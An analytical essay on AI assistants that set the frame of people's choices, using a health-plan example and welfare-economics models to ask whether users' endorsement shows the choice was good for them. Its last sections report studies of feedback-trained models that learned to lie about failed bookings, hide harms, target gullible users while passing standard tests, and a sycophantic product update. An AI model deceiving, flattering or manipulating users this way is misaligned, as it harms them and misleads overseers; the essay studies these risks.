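# AI systems that set the frame of human choices, and whether the resulting endorsement is evidence of welfare

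## What does it mean for an AI system to set the frame of a choice?

When people use an AI system to choose a film, a route or an insurance policy, the system usually orders and describes the options, and it often suggests one. Psychologists and economists have found over several decades that details like these change what people pick. This complicates the common practice in economics of inferring what is good for a person from what the person chooses. If the system's presentation helped to produce the choice, the choice may reflect the presentation more than the person's good.

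Suppose a woman asks an assistant to help her choose between two American health plans, Bronze and Gold. On the exchanges, the public websites where Americans buy their own insurance, bronze plans have low monthly premiums and high out-of-pocket costs, and gold plans have the reverse (Ubel, Comerford and Johnson, *Healthcare.gov 3.0*, 2015). In this made-up example, Bronze costs $300 a month and leaves her to pay the first $6,000 of each year's medical bills (the deductible). Gold costs $450 a month with a deductible of $1,000. Ignoring all other charges, a year with $500 of bills costs her $4,100 under Bronze and $5,900 under Gold, while a year with $4,000 of bills costs $7,600 under Bronze and $6,400 under Gold. Gold becomes cheaper once her bills pass $2,800. She doesn't know what next year's bills will be, and she may care about things besides total cost, such as how badly a surprise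 bill would frighten her.

The assistant can preselect either plan or list it first. It can also truthfully call either one the safe choice, because Gold caps her share of the medical bills at $1,000 and Bronze costs her $150 less every month, whether or not she gets sick.

People already use assistants this way. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* describes a product that helps users weigh the tradeoffs between insurance options, and its *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports 1.6 to 1.9 million ChatGPT messages a week about health insurance, including comparisons of plans. In a survey by the insurance broker eHealth, reported in TechTarget's *Consumers turn to AI to shop for health plans* (2026), 48% of respondents had used AI to review their plan options. OpenAI and eHealth both have a commercial interest in this use, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

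### Frames and the people who set them

A frame is a feature of the presentation that can change which option a person chooses without changing the options themselves. The tick, the order and the word "safe" are all frames. The ticked plan is also the default, the option she gets if she does nothing. Choice architecture is the design of the whole setting in which she chooses, including all its frames. A nudge is a change of frame that someone makes to steer the choice while leaving every option open. In the usual understanding, avoiding a nudge must also take little effort or money.

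Unlike a nudge, a frame doesn't need a purpose. Oregon's health insurance exchange listed the plans with the lowest monthly premiums first. Perhaps nobody there wanted to push people towards cheap premiums, but Ubel and colleagues think this kind of ordering probably made people give premiums more weight in their decisions.

The frame-setter is whoever sets the frame for another person's choice. In the example, this is the assistant together with the company that runs it. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers and interface designers build part of the setting in advance, while the model can also act as a choice architect when it words the options. A public body could be a frame-setter too. In early 2026 the US agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance mainly for older people, asked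 vendors about AI tools that give personalised plan recommendations, according to TechTarget's *CMS solicits information on AI tools for Medicare plan selection*. Frame-setters differ in what they stand to gain. Among human advisers, "independent assisters" are not allowed to take money from insurance companies, a rule that doesn't apply to agents and brokers, according to KFF Health News's *The Ultimate Adulting Task*.

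Anyone who presents a choice has to frame it in some way. Thaler and Sunstein (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism*, describe a cafeteria director who learns that the order of the food affects what customers take. She can arrange it for their benefit, at random, or to make them as fat as possible, but she has to put it in some order. Requiring people to choose, with no option preselected, also affects what they choose. When employers required workers to decide whether to join a savings plan, more joined than under an opt-in rule and fewer than under automatic enrolment.

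### Choice with frames, formally

Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, supply the notation. Standard theory describes a chooser by a function that picks one option from each set A. They add a second argument, the frame f, and write c(A, f) for the option the person chooses from A under f. With A = {Bronze, Gold}, someone who accepts whatever the assistant ticks has

c(A, Bronze ticked) = Bronze and c(A, Gold ticked) = Gold.

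The set A is the same both times.

In one of their models, a person attaches a value u to each option and a bonus β to whichever option is the default. She keeps the default x if u(x) + β(x) is at least as large as u(a) for every other option a, and otherwise takes the option with the highest u. Suppose u(Bronze) = 5 and u(Gold) = 6. If the bonus is 2, she keeps whichever option the assistant preselects, even Bronze, because 5 + 2 is greater than 6. If the bonus is 0.5, she chooses Gold either way.

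Their definition limits a frame to observable information that is "irrelevant in the rational assessment of the alternatives" but still affects the choice. The size of Gold's deductible is therefore not a frame. The assistant's tick next to Gold is harder to classify. Thaler and Sunstein remark that a default savings plan has a certain legitimacy for many employees, perhaps because it seems to result from conscious thought about what suits most people. Similarly, if the assistant has read the woman's medical records, its tick could be real evidence that Gold suits her, and following it could be rational. Such a tick is part advice and part frame. The framing part is whatever influence the tick would still have if the assistant had ticked the box for no good reason.

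### What an assistant can set

The order of the options matters most for a person who takes the first one that is good enough, as in another of Salant and Rubinstein's models. If she finds both plans acceptable, she chooses the one listed first. Wording can matter too. *Healthcare.gov 3.0* describes a survey that asked bus passengers in Durham, North Carolina, which category of plan they would look at first, and swapped the descriptions of gold and bronze for half of them. Among people below the median in mathematical ability, the majority preferred "gold" whichever plan carried the name. This was a convenience sample answering a hypothetical question, so it shows that a label can matter but not how much it affects actual purchases. The unit of time is also a frame. A $24 gap in weekly premiums is a $104 gap in monthly ones, and participants who saw monthly prices chose the higher-premium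 plan less often.

An assistant also decides which options appear, and when. Until late 2009, the Massachusetts health insurance exchange showed shoppers 25 plans at once. It then had them first pick one of three tiers of coverage, and showed them six standardised plans within that tier. After this change, some insurers' market shares moved by a factor of two, according to *Can Consumers Make Affordable Care Affordable?* (Johnson, Hassin and colleagues, 2013). El-Sayed and colleagues add the decoy, a third option that makes one of the other two look better. For example, a gold plan looks like a bargain next to a second gold plan with the same deductible and a higher premium.

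The questions an assistant asks can also frame a choice. According to the Maryland Health Benefit Exchange's *Consumer Decision Support Workgroup Presentation* (2024), New Mexico's exchange asks shoppers whether they want low monthly payments, more predictable costs, or something in between, and asks for the largest medical bill they could afford in a year. A human adviser whom KFF Health News followed began with her client's income, which determines the subsidy, then turned to his monthly budget and medical needs. Such questions collect relevant facts as well as framing the choice. Asking first about the monthly budget plausibly draws attention to premiums, while asking first about the largest affordable bill plausibly draws it to deductibles.

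The last item is timing. In Salant and Rubinstein's deadline model, each option takes a certain time to understand, and a person who has to answer sooner doesn't consider the options that take longer. The adviser told people they didn't have to decide that day. An assistant can say the same, or it can ask for an answer before the chat ends.

A printed brochure fixes most of this the same way for every reader. An assistant can set f separately for each person and adjust it after each reply, which is one reason El-Sayed and colleagues see a new kind of risk in conversational systems. Measuring how far such adjustments move choices requires experiments.

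### Lying, leaving out and arguing

If the assistant tells the woman that Gold has no deductible, it changes what she believes about the plan, which is deception. If it deletes Gold from the enrolment form, it changes A. Both are problems, but neither is a change of frame.

Omission is harder to classify. Suppose the exchange sells 47 plans and the assistant mentions two. The other 45 are still in A, because she could find them on the website, but they are effectively unavailable to someone who reads only the conversation. Or suppose the assistant gives both premiums but leaves out Bronze's $6,000 deductible. Every sentence is true, but she may still end up with a false belief. El-Sayed and colleagues classify selective disclosure as a change to the choice environment, along with defaults and anchors (first figures or suggestions that influence later judgments). That seems right as a description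 of the method, though the result can be as misleading as a lie.

Persuasive argument can be hard to separate from framing. On one account, persuasion is rational when it works by relevant facts and sound reasons, and manipulative when it exploits biases or misrepresents things in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. The same account acknowledges that the line is hard to draw in practice, since a fitness coach may cite good evidence for exercise and shame the client's body in the same session. "You have a chronic illness, so your bills will probably pass $2,800" is a reason to take the Gold plan. If the assistant adds a vivid story about one ruinous hospital stay and leaves out the extra $1,800 a year in premiums, the message is part reason and part frame. Much of what assistants say is probably a similar mix.

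### Five kinds of endorsement

Endorsement is any sign that a person accepts an outcome. The signs differ in when people give them, and they are not equally good.

1. Consent beforehand. The woman tells the assistant to tick whichever plan fits her records, before she knows which one that is. Thaler and Sunstein's example is a savings programme that employees sign up for in advance and that raises their contributions with each pay rise.

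2. The choice itself. She clicks on Gold.

3. Failure to opt out. The assistant ticked Gold and she left it. More than 80% of people on the US insurance marketplaces do not opt out of their default plan, according to *Estimated Plan Enrollment Outcomes After Changes to US Health Insurance Marketplace*, an economic analysis of the rules for automatic renewal. Thaler and Sunstein treat a low number of opt-outs as a sign that people are satisfied enough, yet in the same article they say that inertia may be the main reason why defaults stick. Staying put is not always absent-minded, though. In an experiment by Johnson and colleagues, people who kept a preselected plan still spent 58 to 65% as long on the choice as people who had no default.

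4. Satisfaction afterwards. She rates the plan, or the assistant, highly. Johnson and colleagues asked participants how confident they were of having chosen correctly and got average answers between 6.6 and 7.6 on a nine-point scale. Confidence had almost no correlation (0.09) with having found the most cost-effective plan. Confidence on the spot is of course a different thing from contentment after a year of bills.

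5. Approval after disclosure. The assistant tells her that it ticked Gold and put it first, and that it could have done the same for Bronze, and she still approves.

### Two views of choice and welfare

The best-known defence of steering by frames is libertarian paternalism, Thaler and Sunstein's view that institutions may steer people towards their own good if people remain free to choose otherwise. They argue in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (2003) that default rules and starting points will influence choices in any case, so the influence should at least promote welfare. In *Libertarian Paternalism* they wanted "better off" measured as objectively as possible, but in their later book *Nudge* (2008) the test is whether choosers are better off by their own judgment.

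Whether endorsement can show that depends on how welfare (how well a person's life goes for that person) relates to choice. On one view, choice defines welfare, so to say that Gold is better for her is just to say that she chooses it. On the other, choice is fallible evidence of welfare, roughly as a thermometer reading is evidence of temperature. Thaler and Sunstein say that the claim that people choose in their own best interest is either a tautology, as on the first view, or testable, as on the second. They think it is testable and false.

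The view that choice defines well-being runs into difficulty when frames affect what a person chooses. If she picks Bronze under one frame and Gold under another, the view implies that each plan is better for her than the other, so anyone who holds it needs a further rule about which choices count. Salant and Rubinstein's formalism is neutral on this view, but they consider it a strong assumption to equate choice with well-being and think the two are in principle independent.

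The evidential view allows for mistakes, but it needs an idea of welfare that is independent of the choice. Johnson and colleagues had one, because they told participants how much care they would use and asked for the most cost-effective plan. People found it 42% of the time among four plans and 21% among eight, which was no better than chance. In real life, the woman doesn't know what next year's medical bills will be, and cost is only part of what she cares about, so there is no known right answer to compare her choice with.

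Suppose the assistant ticked Gold, put it first and called it safe, and she took it, kept it and said she was glad. The assistant could have done the same for Bronze, and she might have been just as glad. To what extent is her endorsement evidence that Gold was good for her?

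## What do choices reveal when someone else picks the frame?

Economists who use choices to judge welfare need a rule for cases where a person's choices conflict. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose relying on the choices that stay the same under every frame and treating the others as inconclusive. This works well when frames matter only a little. It is harder to apply when an assistant picks the frame for each user, because the data usually can't show which choices would have stayed the same under other frames, and a skilled enough frame-setter may leave few such choices.

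### Choices that never reverse

Bernheim and Rangel describe a choice situation as a pair (X, d). X is the set of options, and d is an "ancillary condition", a feature of the setting that may affect behaviour but that a planner wouldn't count when judging the outcome. Salant and Rubinstein call this a frame. A person unambiguously chooses x over y, written x P* y, if she never chooses y when x is available, whatever the other options and the ancillary condition.

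If the woman from the insurance example chooses Gold whichever plan the assistant ticks, and no other frame changes her choice, then Gold ranks above Bronze (Gold P* Bronze). If she keeps whichever plan the assistant ticked, she sometimes chooses Gold over Bronze and sometimes Bronze over Gold, so neither ranks above the other. The criterion may still rank other pairs. Suppose the exchange also sells a second gold plan with the same deductible and a premium $40 higher, and she never chooses it when the cheaper one is available. Then the cheaper gold plan ranks above the more expensive one, even though her choice between Gold and Bronze depends on which is ticked.

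An option is a "weak welfare optimum" if she doesn't unambiguously choose any other option in the set over it. Anything she picks from the set under some frame is therefore an optimum, so P* never overrules a choice. Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* is also the most informative relation that never overrules a choice, since any other such relation leaves unranked every pair that P* leaves unranked. They also prove that P* is acyclic, which means a planner who uses it can't move someone through a series of improvements that ends where it began.

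The more frames change people's choices, the less the relation can rank. One of Bernheim and Rangel's examples is anchoring by an arbitrary number. With made-up figures, suppose the woman is deciding how much to spend each month on extra cover. She spends $20 after hearing a low number, $50 after a high one, and amounts in between after numbers in between. Every amount from $20 to $50 is then a welfare optimum, and no amount outside that range is. As the anchor's effect shrinks, the range narrows to a single amount, which is the answer standard economics would give. Bernheim and Rangel prove a general version of this, so small framing effects add little ambiguity about welfare. They acknowledge that the relation can become "extremely coarse" when choices conflict severely.

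### One frame per person

Someone has to see the woman choose under both ticks to establish that she takes Gold whatever the assistant ticks. Usually nobody does, because she enrols once a year on one screen. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, raise the practical objection to Bernheim and Rangel that analysts typically observe each person under a single frame, so they can't tell which choices are consistent. If she enrols in Gold when Gold is ticked, she could be someone who always takes Gold or who takes whatever is ticked.

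Goldin and Reck get part of the missing information back by comparing groups. In their illustration, an internet company wants to use its customers' data for advertising. When customers must opt in, 40% give permission. When they must opt out, 65% do. The method needs several assumptions:

- The frame that a customer sees has nothing to do with what she would choose under either frame.
- The frame pulls everyone it affects in the same direction (frame monotonicity).
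- People who would choose the same thing under both frames choose what they prefer.

Given these, the 40% who opted in prefer to share their data and the 35% who opted out prefer not to, because both groups went against the default. The remaining 25% follow the default. Among consistent choosers, 40 out of 75 (53%) prefer sharing. Across all customers, the share could be anywhere from 40% to 65%, depending on what the 25% would prefer. Their choices don't show which they prefer, yet they are the people whose outcome the company decides when it picks the default.

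The 25% may not resemble everyone else. In data on workplace pensions, Goldin and Reck found a strong positive relationship between employees' sensitivity to the default and their preference for enrolling. They also found that employees likely to leave the firm within two years disproportionately preferred not to enroll.

An assistant that looks at the user before choosing the frame violates the first assumption. Of the same 100 customers, 40 always share their data, 35 always refuse and 25 follow the default. If the company can tell them apart, it can show the opt-in page to the 35 who always refuse and the opt-out page to everyone else. All 65 people on the opt-out page then share their data, and none of the 35 on the opt-in page do. An analyst who applied the earlier calculation would conclude that all 100 follow the default, when 75 of them would have made the same choice on either page.

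Outsiders often see only the totals of people's choices. In *Frame-Dependent Random Utility*, Cheung and Masatlioglu (2025) study what total sales can show about individual buyers when a platform recommends or labels some of its products. They assume that a label can only raise the value a buyer sees in the product that carries it. In one of their examples, 70% of buyers choose product *a* when nothing has a label, 45% when either *b* or *c* has one, and 10% when both do. Under that assumption, buyers' attraction to labels can't explain these figures. Anyone who leaves *a* for *b* when both rivals have labels would also have left when only *b* had one, and the same is true of *c*. Each label alone lowers *a*'s share by 25 percentage points, so the two together can lower it by at most 50, which would leave *a* with at least 20% of buyers, not 10%.

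So totals can sometimes refute a theory of how people choose, but only if the labels vary. If a platform always labels the same product, we can't compare totals under different labels.

### A frame for every choice

Even with complete data, there would be a second problem. P* requires that no ancillary condition reverses the choice, so each new frame an assistant discovers can remove a ranking but can't add one. Suppose the woman takes Gold whichever plan the assistant ticks. She might still take Bronze if the assistant ticks it, lists it first, calls it safe and opens by asking about her monthly budget. Once the assistant finds that combination, Gold P* Bronze no longer holds, even though neither the plans nor the woman has changed.

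Salant and Rubinstein give an extreme example. A buyer multiplies the value of each option by the number of advertisements she has seen for it, and picks the option with the highest result. Suppose Bronze is worth 5 to her, Gold 6, and a terrible third plan 1. With one advertisement for each, she picks Gold. If Bronze has two and the others one, she picks Bronze, because 10 is more than 6. If the terrible plan has seven and the others one, she picks the terrible plan. She chooses every plan under some frame, so even the terrible one is a welfare optimum by Bernheim and Rangel's criterion. A list of the plans she might choose contains all three, and so carries "no information about decision making", in Salant and Rubinstein's words.

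Anyone who records the advertisements along with the choices still has the information. In this example, Bronze overtakes Gold once it gets more than 1.2 advertisements for each one Gold gets, which is the ratio of the two values. A company with detailed logs could therefore know much more about its users than a regulator who sees only enrolments. But it would need the right model of how the buyer chooses, and Goldin and Reck cite work by Benkert and Netzer in which even a complete model is sometimes not enough.

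A similar loss occurs when the buyer takes the first acceptable plan on the list. All the acceptable plans tie, which hides the fact that some are better than others. Salant and Rubinstein point out that a planner who controlled the order would still want to put the better ones first.

Bernheim and Rangel propose excluding some choice situations. They say that a theory that tried to cover every conceivable situation would have to remove those that confuse or manipulate the chooser. Their main test is whether she understood her options. American visitors to Britain sometimes look left, step into the road and get hit by a car coming from the right. Nobody infers that they wanted to be hit, because they weren't paying attention to the relevant facts. By the same reasoning, an analyst could discard the woman's choice of Bronze if a simple quiz showed that she had missed the $6,000 deductible.

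This removes frames that work through misunderstanding, but many frames work without it. The woman may be able to recite both premiums and both deductibles and still keep whichever plan has the tick. Bernheim (2008) faces the same difficulty in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, where he argues that unambiguous choice is a reliable sign of well-being. He means a choice that others can't reverse "without misleading, confusing, or coercing" the person. Changing the order of two plans doesn't obviously mislead, confuse or coerce anyone, so the conflicting choices aren't excluded.

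One could go further and exclude every choice that an assistant framed in order to steer it. For someone who does most of her shopping through an assistant, this might leave very few choices. Bernheim and Rangel accept that choice is an insufficient guide when most of a person's choices are suspect, and suggest substituting the choices of similar people who decide soundly. But they have in mind dementia, severe brain injury and early childhood, and it would be strange to put a competent adult in the same category because she shops through an assistant.

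Letting the woman choose her own frame doesn't settle the matter either, partly because someone has to word the question that asks her to choose. Bernheim and Rangel treat a choice between choice situations as one more choice situation. Including it in the analysis can only make the relation coarser, and giving it priority over her other choices requires a reason from outside those choices.

### Frames that come from the chooser

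The discussion so far has assumed that frames come from outside the person and don't affect how outcomes are ranked. Dalton and Ghosal (2011), in *Decisions with Endogenous Frames*, object to both assumptions. They distinguish exogenous frames, which stay the same whatever the person does, from endogenous frames, which her actions help to produce. For example, people set themselves deadlines to overcome procrastination, and their aspirations adapt to what they do. They argue that frames matter for welfare and policy even if the person takes them as given when choosing.

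In their model, how well a person does depends on her action a and on the frame q she ends up with. A feedback map, π, takes an action and the old frame and gives the new frame. A pair (a, q) is consistent if q = π(a, q), meaning that the action reproduces the frame. A rational chooser understands the feedback and picks the best consistent pair she can reach. A "behavioural" chooser picks the best action for the current frame and wrongly assumes that the frame won't change.

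Their example of addiction has these payoffs:

| | Healthy | Less healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Not smoking | 1 | −1 |
| Smoking | 2 | 0 |

Smoking leads to the less healthy state, and not smoking leads to the healthy one. In either state, smoking is worth one point more than not smoking, so the behavioural chooser always smokes and ends up with 0. If she had taken the feedback into account, she would have abstained and ended up with 1. She chooses smoking under every frame, so smoking P* not smoking, even though smoking leaves her worse off. Dalton and Ghosal prove that this contradiction can't arise when frames are exogenous.

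Their word "frame" includes moods, beliefs, aspirations and, in this example, health. Health plainly affects how well a person's life goes, so it isn't a frame in Salant and Rubinstein's narrower sense. It is much easier to agree that frames matter for welfare when the frame is a damaged lung than when it is a ticked box. Bernheim would also describe the case differently, because he holds that if a person's behaviour seems to determine the ancillary condition, the analyst has defined the problem incorrectly and should describe the whole sequence of decisions.

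The model also has no second party. Dalton and Ghosal compare it to a game in which one self picks the actions and another picks the frames, but they call this likeness purely formal, and both selves belong to the same person. In the model, her actions mechanically determine the frame. An assistant, by contrast, selects a frame according to its own objective and its information about her. She finds the tick already in place, much as in the exogenous case, but for an analyst it is not exogenous, since the assistant may have placed it because of what she is like. Dalton and Ghosal's results don't cover that combination.

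A recommender that learns from clicks could restore the feedback from choices to the frame. Suppose the woman picks a low-premium plan one year, so the assistant leads with premiums the next year, and she picks a low-premium plan again. In a similar example from Dalton and Ghosal about aspirations, keeping the status quo with low aspirations is worth 1, changing things with high aspirations is worth 2, and any mismatch is worth 0. Both matched pairs are stable, so a person can remain in the worse one indefinitely, though a one-off change of frame could move her to the better one. Such a change would have no lasting effect on the smoker, who smokes under either frame. Dalton and Ghosal suggest helping people like her see the feedback, and calculate that she would stop smoking if the probability that she took it into account were above one half.

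A frame might also affect welfare in a way that is harder to observe. Bernheim describes a man who splits a prize equally with a partner to avoid feeling guilty. He might be happier if someone else imposed a split that gave him everything, because then it wouldn't be his fault. None of his choices can reveal this, because he is responsible whenever he chooses. Similarly, the woman may be better off when the assistant picks her plan, simply because she won't blame herself after an expensive year, but her own choice between Gold and Bronze wouldn't show this.

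### One hundred users and a default

If each user has a plan that is better for her, we can treat her acceptance of a default as evidence about which plan that is. The strength of that evidence depends mainly on how many people would have accepted whatever default they were given.

In an invented example, an assistant serves 100 users. Thirty always take Gold, thirty always take Bronze, and forty take whichever plan is the default. The consistent choosers know which plan is better for them, so Gold is better for the first thirty and Bronze for the second. Gold is better for half of the forty frame-dependent choosers, and Bronze is better for the other half. Before anyone chooses, the probability that Gold is better for a random user is therefore 50%.

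The assistant makes Gold the default for everyone, and 70 users accept it. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a user's acceptance supports the claim that Gold is better for her. It is the probability that she accepts if Gold is better for her, divided by the probability that she accepts if Bronze is. All 50 users who are better off with Gold accept, so the first probability is 1.0. Of the 50 who are better off with Bronze, the 20 frame-dependent ones accept, so the second is 0.4. The ratio is 1.0/0.4 = 2.5. A user's acceptance therefore changes the odds that Gold is better for her from even to 2.5 to 1, or from a probability of 50% to 71%.

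The table repeats the calculation with different numbers of frame-dependent users, always dividing the consistent choosers equally between the two plans.

| Frame-dependent users | Users who accept Gold | Likelihood ratio | Probability that Gold is better for an accepter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | no upper limit | 100% |
| 40 | 70 | 2.5 | 71% |
| 80 | 90 | 1.25 | 56% |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 50% |

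If a share k of users is frame-dependent, the ratio is 1/k and the probability is 1/(1 + k). As k rises, acceptance becomes more common but weaker as evidence. A company that reported 90% acceptance would probably sound more successful than one that reported 70%, but in this example each acceptance at the first company is weaker evidence.

The 71% is also an average over two groups. For the 30 accepters who always take Gold, the probability is 100%. For the 40 who took it because it was the default, it is 50%, the same as before they accepted. Acceptance is informative here only because it raises the probability that the user is a consistent chooser.

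Consistent choosers can be wrong about their own interest, contrary to the assumption above. Dalton and Ghosal's smoker is consistent and wrong, and Johnson and colleagues' participants often missed the most cost-effective plan. If the 60 consistent choosers are right only 80% of the time, the probability that Gold is better for an accepter falls from 71% to 63%. Goldin and Reck's pension data suggest that the even split assumed among frame-dependent users may also be wrong. If Gold is better for 80% of them and the consistent choosers are always right, the probability for an accepter is 89%. For a user known to be frame-dependent, it is 80%, and her acceptance does not change it.

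### Refusals, targeted defaults and reliable setters

A user who refuses the default provides much better evidence than one who accepts it. In the original example, 30 people turn down Gold, and Bronze is better for all of them. Goldin and Reck's method depends on the same idea, since it treats people who choose against the frame as consistent choosers.

This works only if nobody rejects defaults on principle, perhaps because they distrust whoever set them. Suppose 10 of the 40 frame-dependent users always do the opposite of what the assistant suggests, and each plan is better for half of them. Then 40 people refuse Gold, and Bronze is better for 35 of them (88%). Gold is better for 75% of the people who accept it. Refusal is still stronger evidence than acceptance, but its advantage disappears if there are as many contrary users as compliant ones.

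Goldin and Reck note that if some people choose against the frame, which violates frame monotonicity, most people may prefer one option while most choose the other under every observed frame. For example, suppose 20 people always take Gold, 30 always take Bronze, 25 follow the default and 25 defy it. Under either default, 45 take Gold and 55 take Bronze. But if all 50 people whose choice depends on the default prefer Gold, then 70 of the 100 prefer it.

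Targeting weakens the evidence more. Suppose the assistant can predict which of the original 100 users follow defaults. It preselects Gold for those 40 and shows the other 60 a page with nothing preselected. All 40 accept, though Gold is better for only 20 of them. Because they accept whether or not Gold is better for them, the likelihood ratio is 1 and their acceptance doesn't show which of them are better off with Gold. An outsider who knew the mix of users but not about the targeting would estimate a 71% chance that Gold is better for each accepter, when the chance is 50%. The company could still truthfully advertise that every user who saw the Gold default kept it.

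A well-informed assistant might use its predictions to help. Suppose it matches the default to the user's interest 90% of the time. When it preselects Gold for a frame-dependent user, there is a 90% chance that Gold is better for her. Her acceptance doesn't change that probability, because she would have accepted Bronze too. The good evidence that Gold suits her comes from the assistant's reliability.

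Only the consistent choosers' responses help show how reliable the assistant is, because frame-dependent users would accept just as readily from one that was right 10% of the time. If the assistant is 90% reliable for everyone, it ticks Gold for 50 of the 100 users, and 47 of them accept. If it is 10% reliable, it also ticks Gold for 50, but only 23 accept. Many refusals therefore suggest that the assistant is unreliable, but few refusals are reassuring only if it treats both types of user alike. An assistant could keep refusals rare by serving the consistent choosers well, while selling the rest whichever plan earned the company more.

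### If choice defines welfare

Someone who thinks choice defines welfare can reject the whole calculation. On this view, there is no separate fact about which plan is better for a user, so her acceptance can't be evidence of one. Bernheim and Rangel write that choices arguably provide guidance "because they are choices", rather than because they reflect something else. Bernheim connects this position with libertarian philosophers such as Robert Nozick, who regard self-determination as a right rather than a means to happiness.

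This is simple for the 60 consistent choosers, but for the 40 frame-dependent users it ranks the plans differently depending on which one is ticked. Bernheim and Rangel accept the conflict and leave the plans unranked for those users, so both are welfare optima.

That avoids the contradiction, but it makes a frame-setter very hard to criticise. By their criterion, nobody can improve on a choice that counts towards welfare, so an assistant that puts all 40 people into the more profitable plan hasn't made them worse off, and one that carefully matches each person to a plan hasn't made them better off. A company therefore can't cite their acceptance as proof of a benefit.

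A defender could break the tie by counting only the choice the user actually made. Gold would then be better for her because the assistant ticked Gold, and Bronze would have been better if it had ticked Bronze. Whoever set the frame would decide what was good for her, which is an odd result for a view based on self-determination.

Bernheim also offers a more modest defence, that respecting people's choices generally promotes their well-being. This is plausible for many choices, but it treats choice as a sign of well-being, so we still have to ask how good a sign it is. When the 40 accept a default, their choice has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it provides no evidence about their welfare.

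## How far can an AI system move choices by changing the presentation?

The previous examples assumed that 40 people in 100 follow the frame. The real number depends partly on how good the frame-setter is at finding frames that work. In laboratory experiments, trained or instructed systems have shifted up to about a third of choices, but most of those systems controlled more than the presentation. There is little comparable evidence from assistants in everyday use.

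### A loop that finds frames

An assistant can learn to steer people without anyone intending it to. Suppose it recommends the Gold plan to everyone and gets credit for each user who enrols. It can open the conversation by asking about the monthly budget, showing the two plans side by side, or asking for the largest medical bill the user could afford. At first it uses all three openings equally often and records who enrols. Then it shifts toward the openings that lead to more enrolments, and keeps recording.

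In the earlier group of 100 users, 30 always choose Gold, 30 always choose Bronze and 40 choose according to the frame. If 10 of those 40 choose Gold after the budget question, 20 after the side-by-side display and 35 after the question about the largest bill, Gold's share of all users is 40%, 50% or 65%. The assistant starts at about 52%, the average of the three, and ends near 65%, when it uses the third opening almost every time, and nobody at the company has to pick that opening or know why it works.

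All the differences in enrolment come from the 40 frame-dependent users, so the assistant is learning only from people whose choices the frame decides.

The assistant can also learn useful things from the same loop. If it may recommend either plan, it can raise enrolment by recommending Gold to people with high bills or by explaining deductibles more clearly. But enrolment figures alone don't show whether the assistant got better at matching people to plans or at getting them to enrol.

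A loop of this kind seems to have worked against a campaign to get users to sleep on one of China's largest short-video platforms. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes the campaign, which promoted short clips of celebrities telling viewers to go to sleep. For about a week in 2022, the platform raised the clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users, until each had received one clip. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign.

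Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. When those users responded to the clips, it updated its estimate of their tastes and showed them more celebrity videos. The researchers describe this as a correction that brought the feed closer to what people wanted. They may be right about which videos people prefer, but that doesn't mean people were better off watching them at three in the morning. The platform had run the campaign because it worried that they weren't.

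The size of the effect is a little surprising, because a clip reached only 18.5% of the treated users and 2.3% of the others. If the 14.75% is an average over the whole treated group, the whole effect comes from roughly one user in six.

### Training on approval

Companies usually train language models on ratings from paid annotators. They can also use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give, which are free and arrive continuously. But a company may also want to cite those user ratings as evidence that the assistant helps people, and it would then be measuring the success of the training by the same endorsement it trained the model to get.

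Suppose 80% of well-served users and 30% of badly served users give a thumbs-up before this training. A thumbs-up then has a likelihood ratio of about 2.7 in favour of good service. The training rewards whatever gets more approval, including better answers, flattery and silence about bad news. If the rates rise to 95% and 80%, the ratio falls to about 1.2. Users are happier on average, but a thumbs-up is much weaker evidence that the assistant served them well.

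Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tried this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model its developer had trained to be safe, and used other language models to play the users and rate its replies. In each round, they trained the model towards replies that got a thumbs-up and away from those that got a thumbs-down, then collected new conversations with the updated model.

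Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and failed, but the user couldn't see the failure. The model learned to claim that the booking had worked, or to ask whether the user really wanted to visit New York in this weather. In another setting, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the model learned to leave out the bad consequences. The false claim is plain deception, but the question about the weather is close to framing.

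Williams and colleagues then made only some of the users exploitable, with background descriptions hinting that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while it behaved properly with nearly everyone else. The manipulative models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Continued safety training did little to remove the behaviour, and using another model to filter out bad conversations sometimes produced subtler manipulation.

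The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and the model is small and now old. The study therefore shows that this training can produce such behaviour, but not how often it does. A milder case occurred in a real product a few months later. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become excessively flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company named a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one probable contributor. Small trials before the release had suggested that users liked the new version.

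### Learning how people respond

Simulated users may be easier to steer than real ones. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) tested a learned strategy on real people. They trained a neural network to predict how people behave in a simple task and a second system, the adversary, to steer that network. They then tested the adversary on new participants in three tasks.

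In the first task, 157 people chose repeatedly between two squares, and some choices earned a smiley face worth one cent. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, but it could choose when. People picked its target square 70% of the time, though equal rewards might lead one to expect 50%. The adversary assigned rewards to the target square when the person would probably choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose that one. This strategy depended on a good model of people. An adversary trained on a standard learning algorithm drew only 58% of choices to the target when the researchers ran it against their model of human players.

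In the second task, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary controlled only when the rare shapes appeared. The 139 people who faced it averaged 11.7 errors in 350 trials, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

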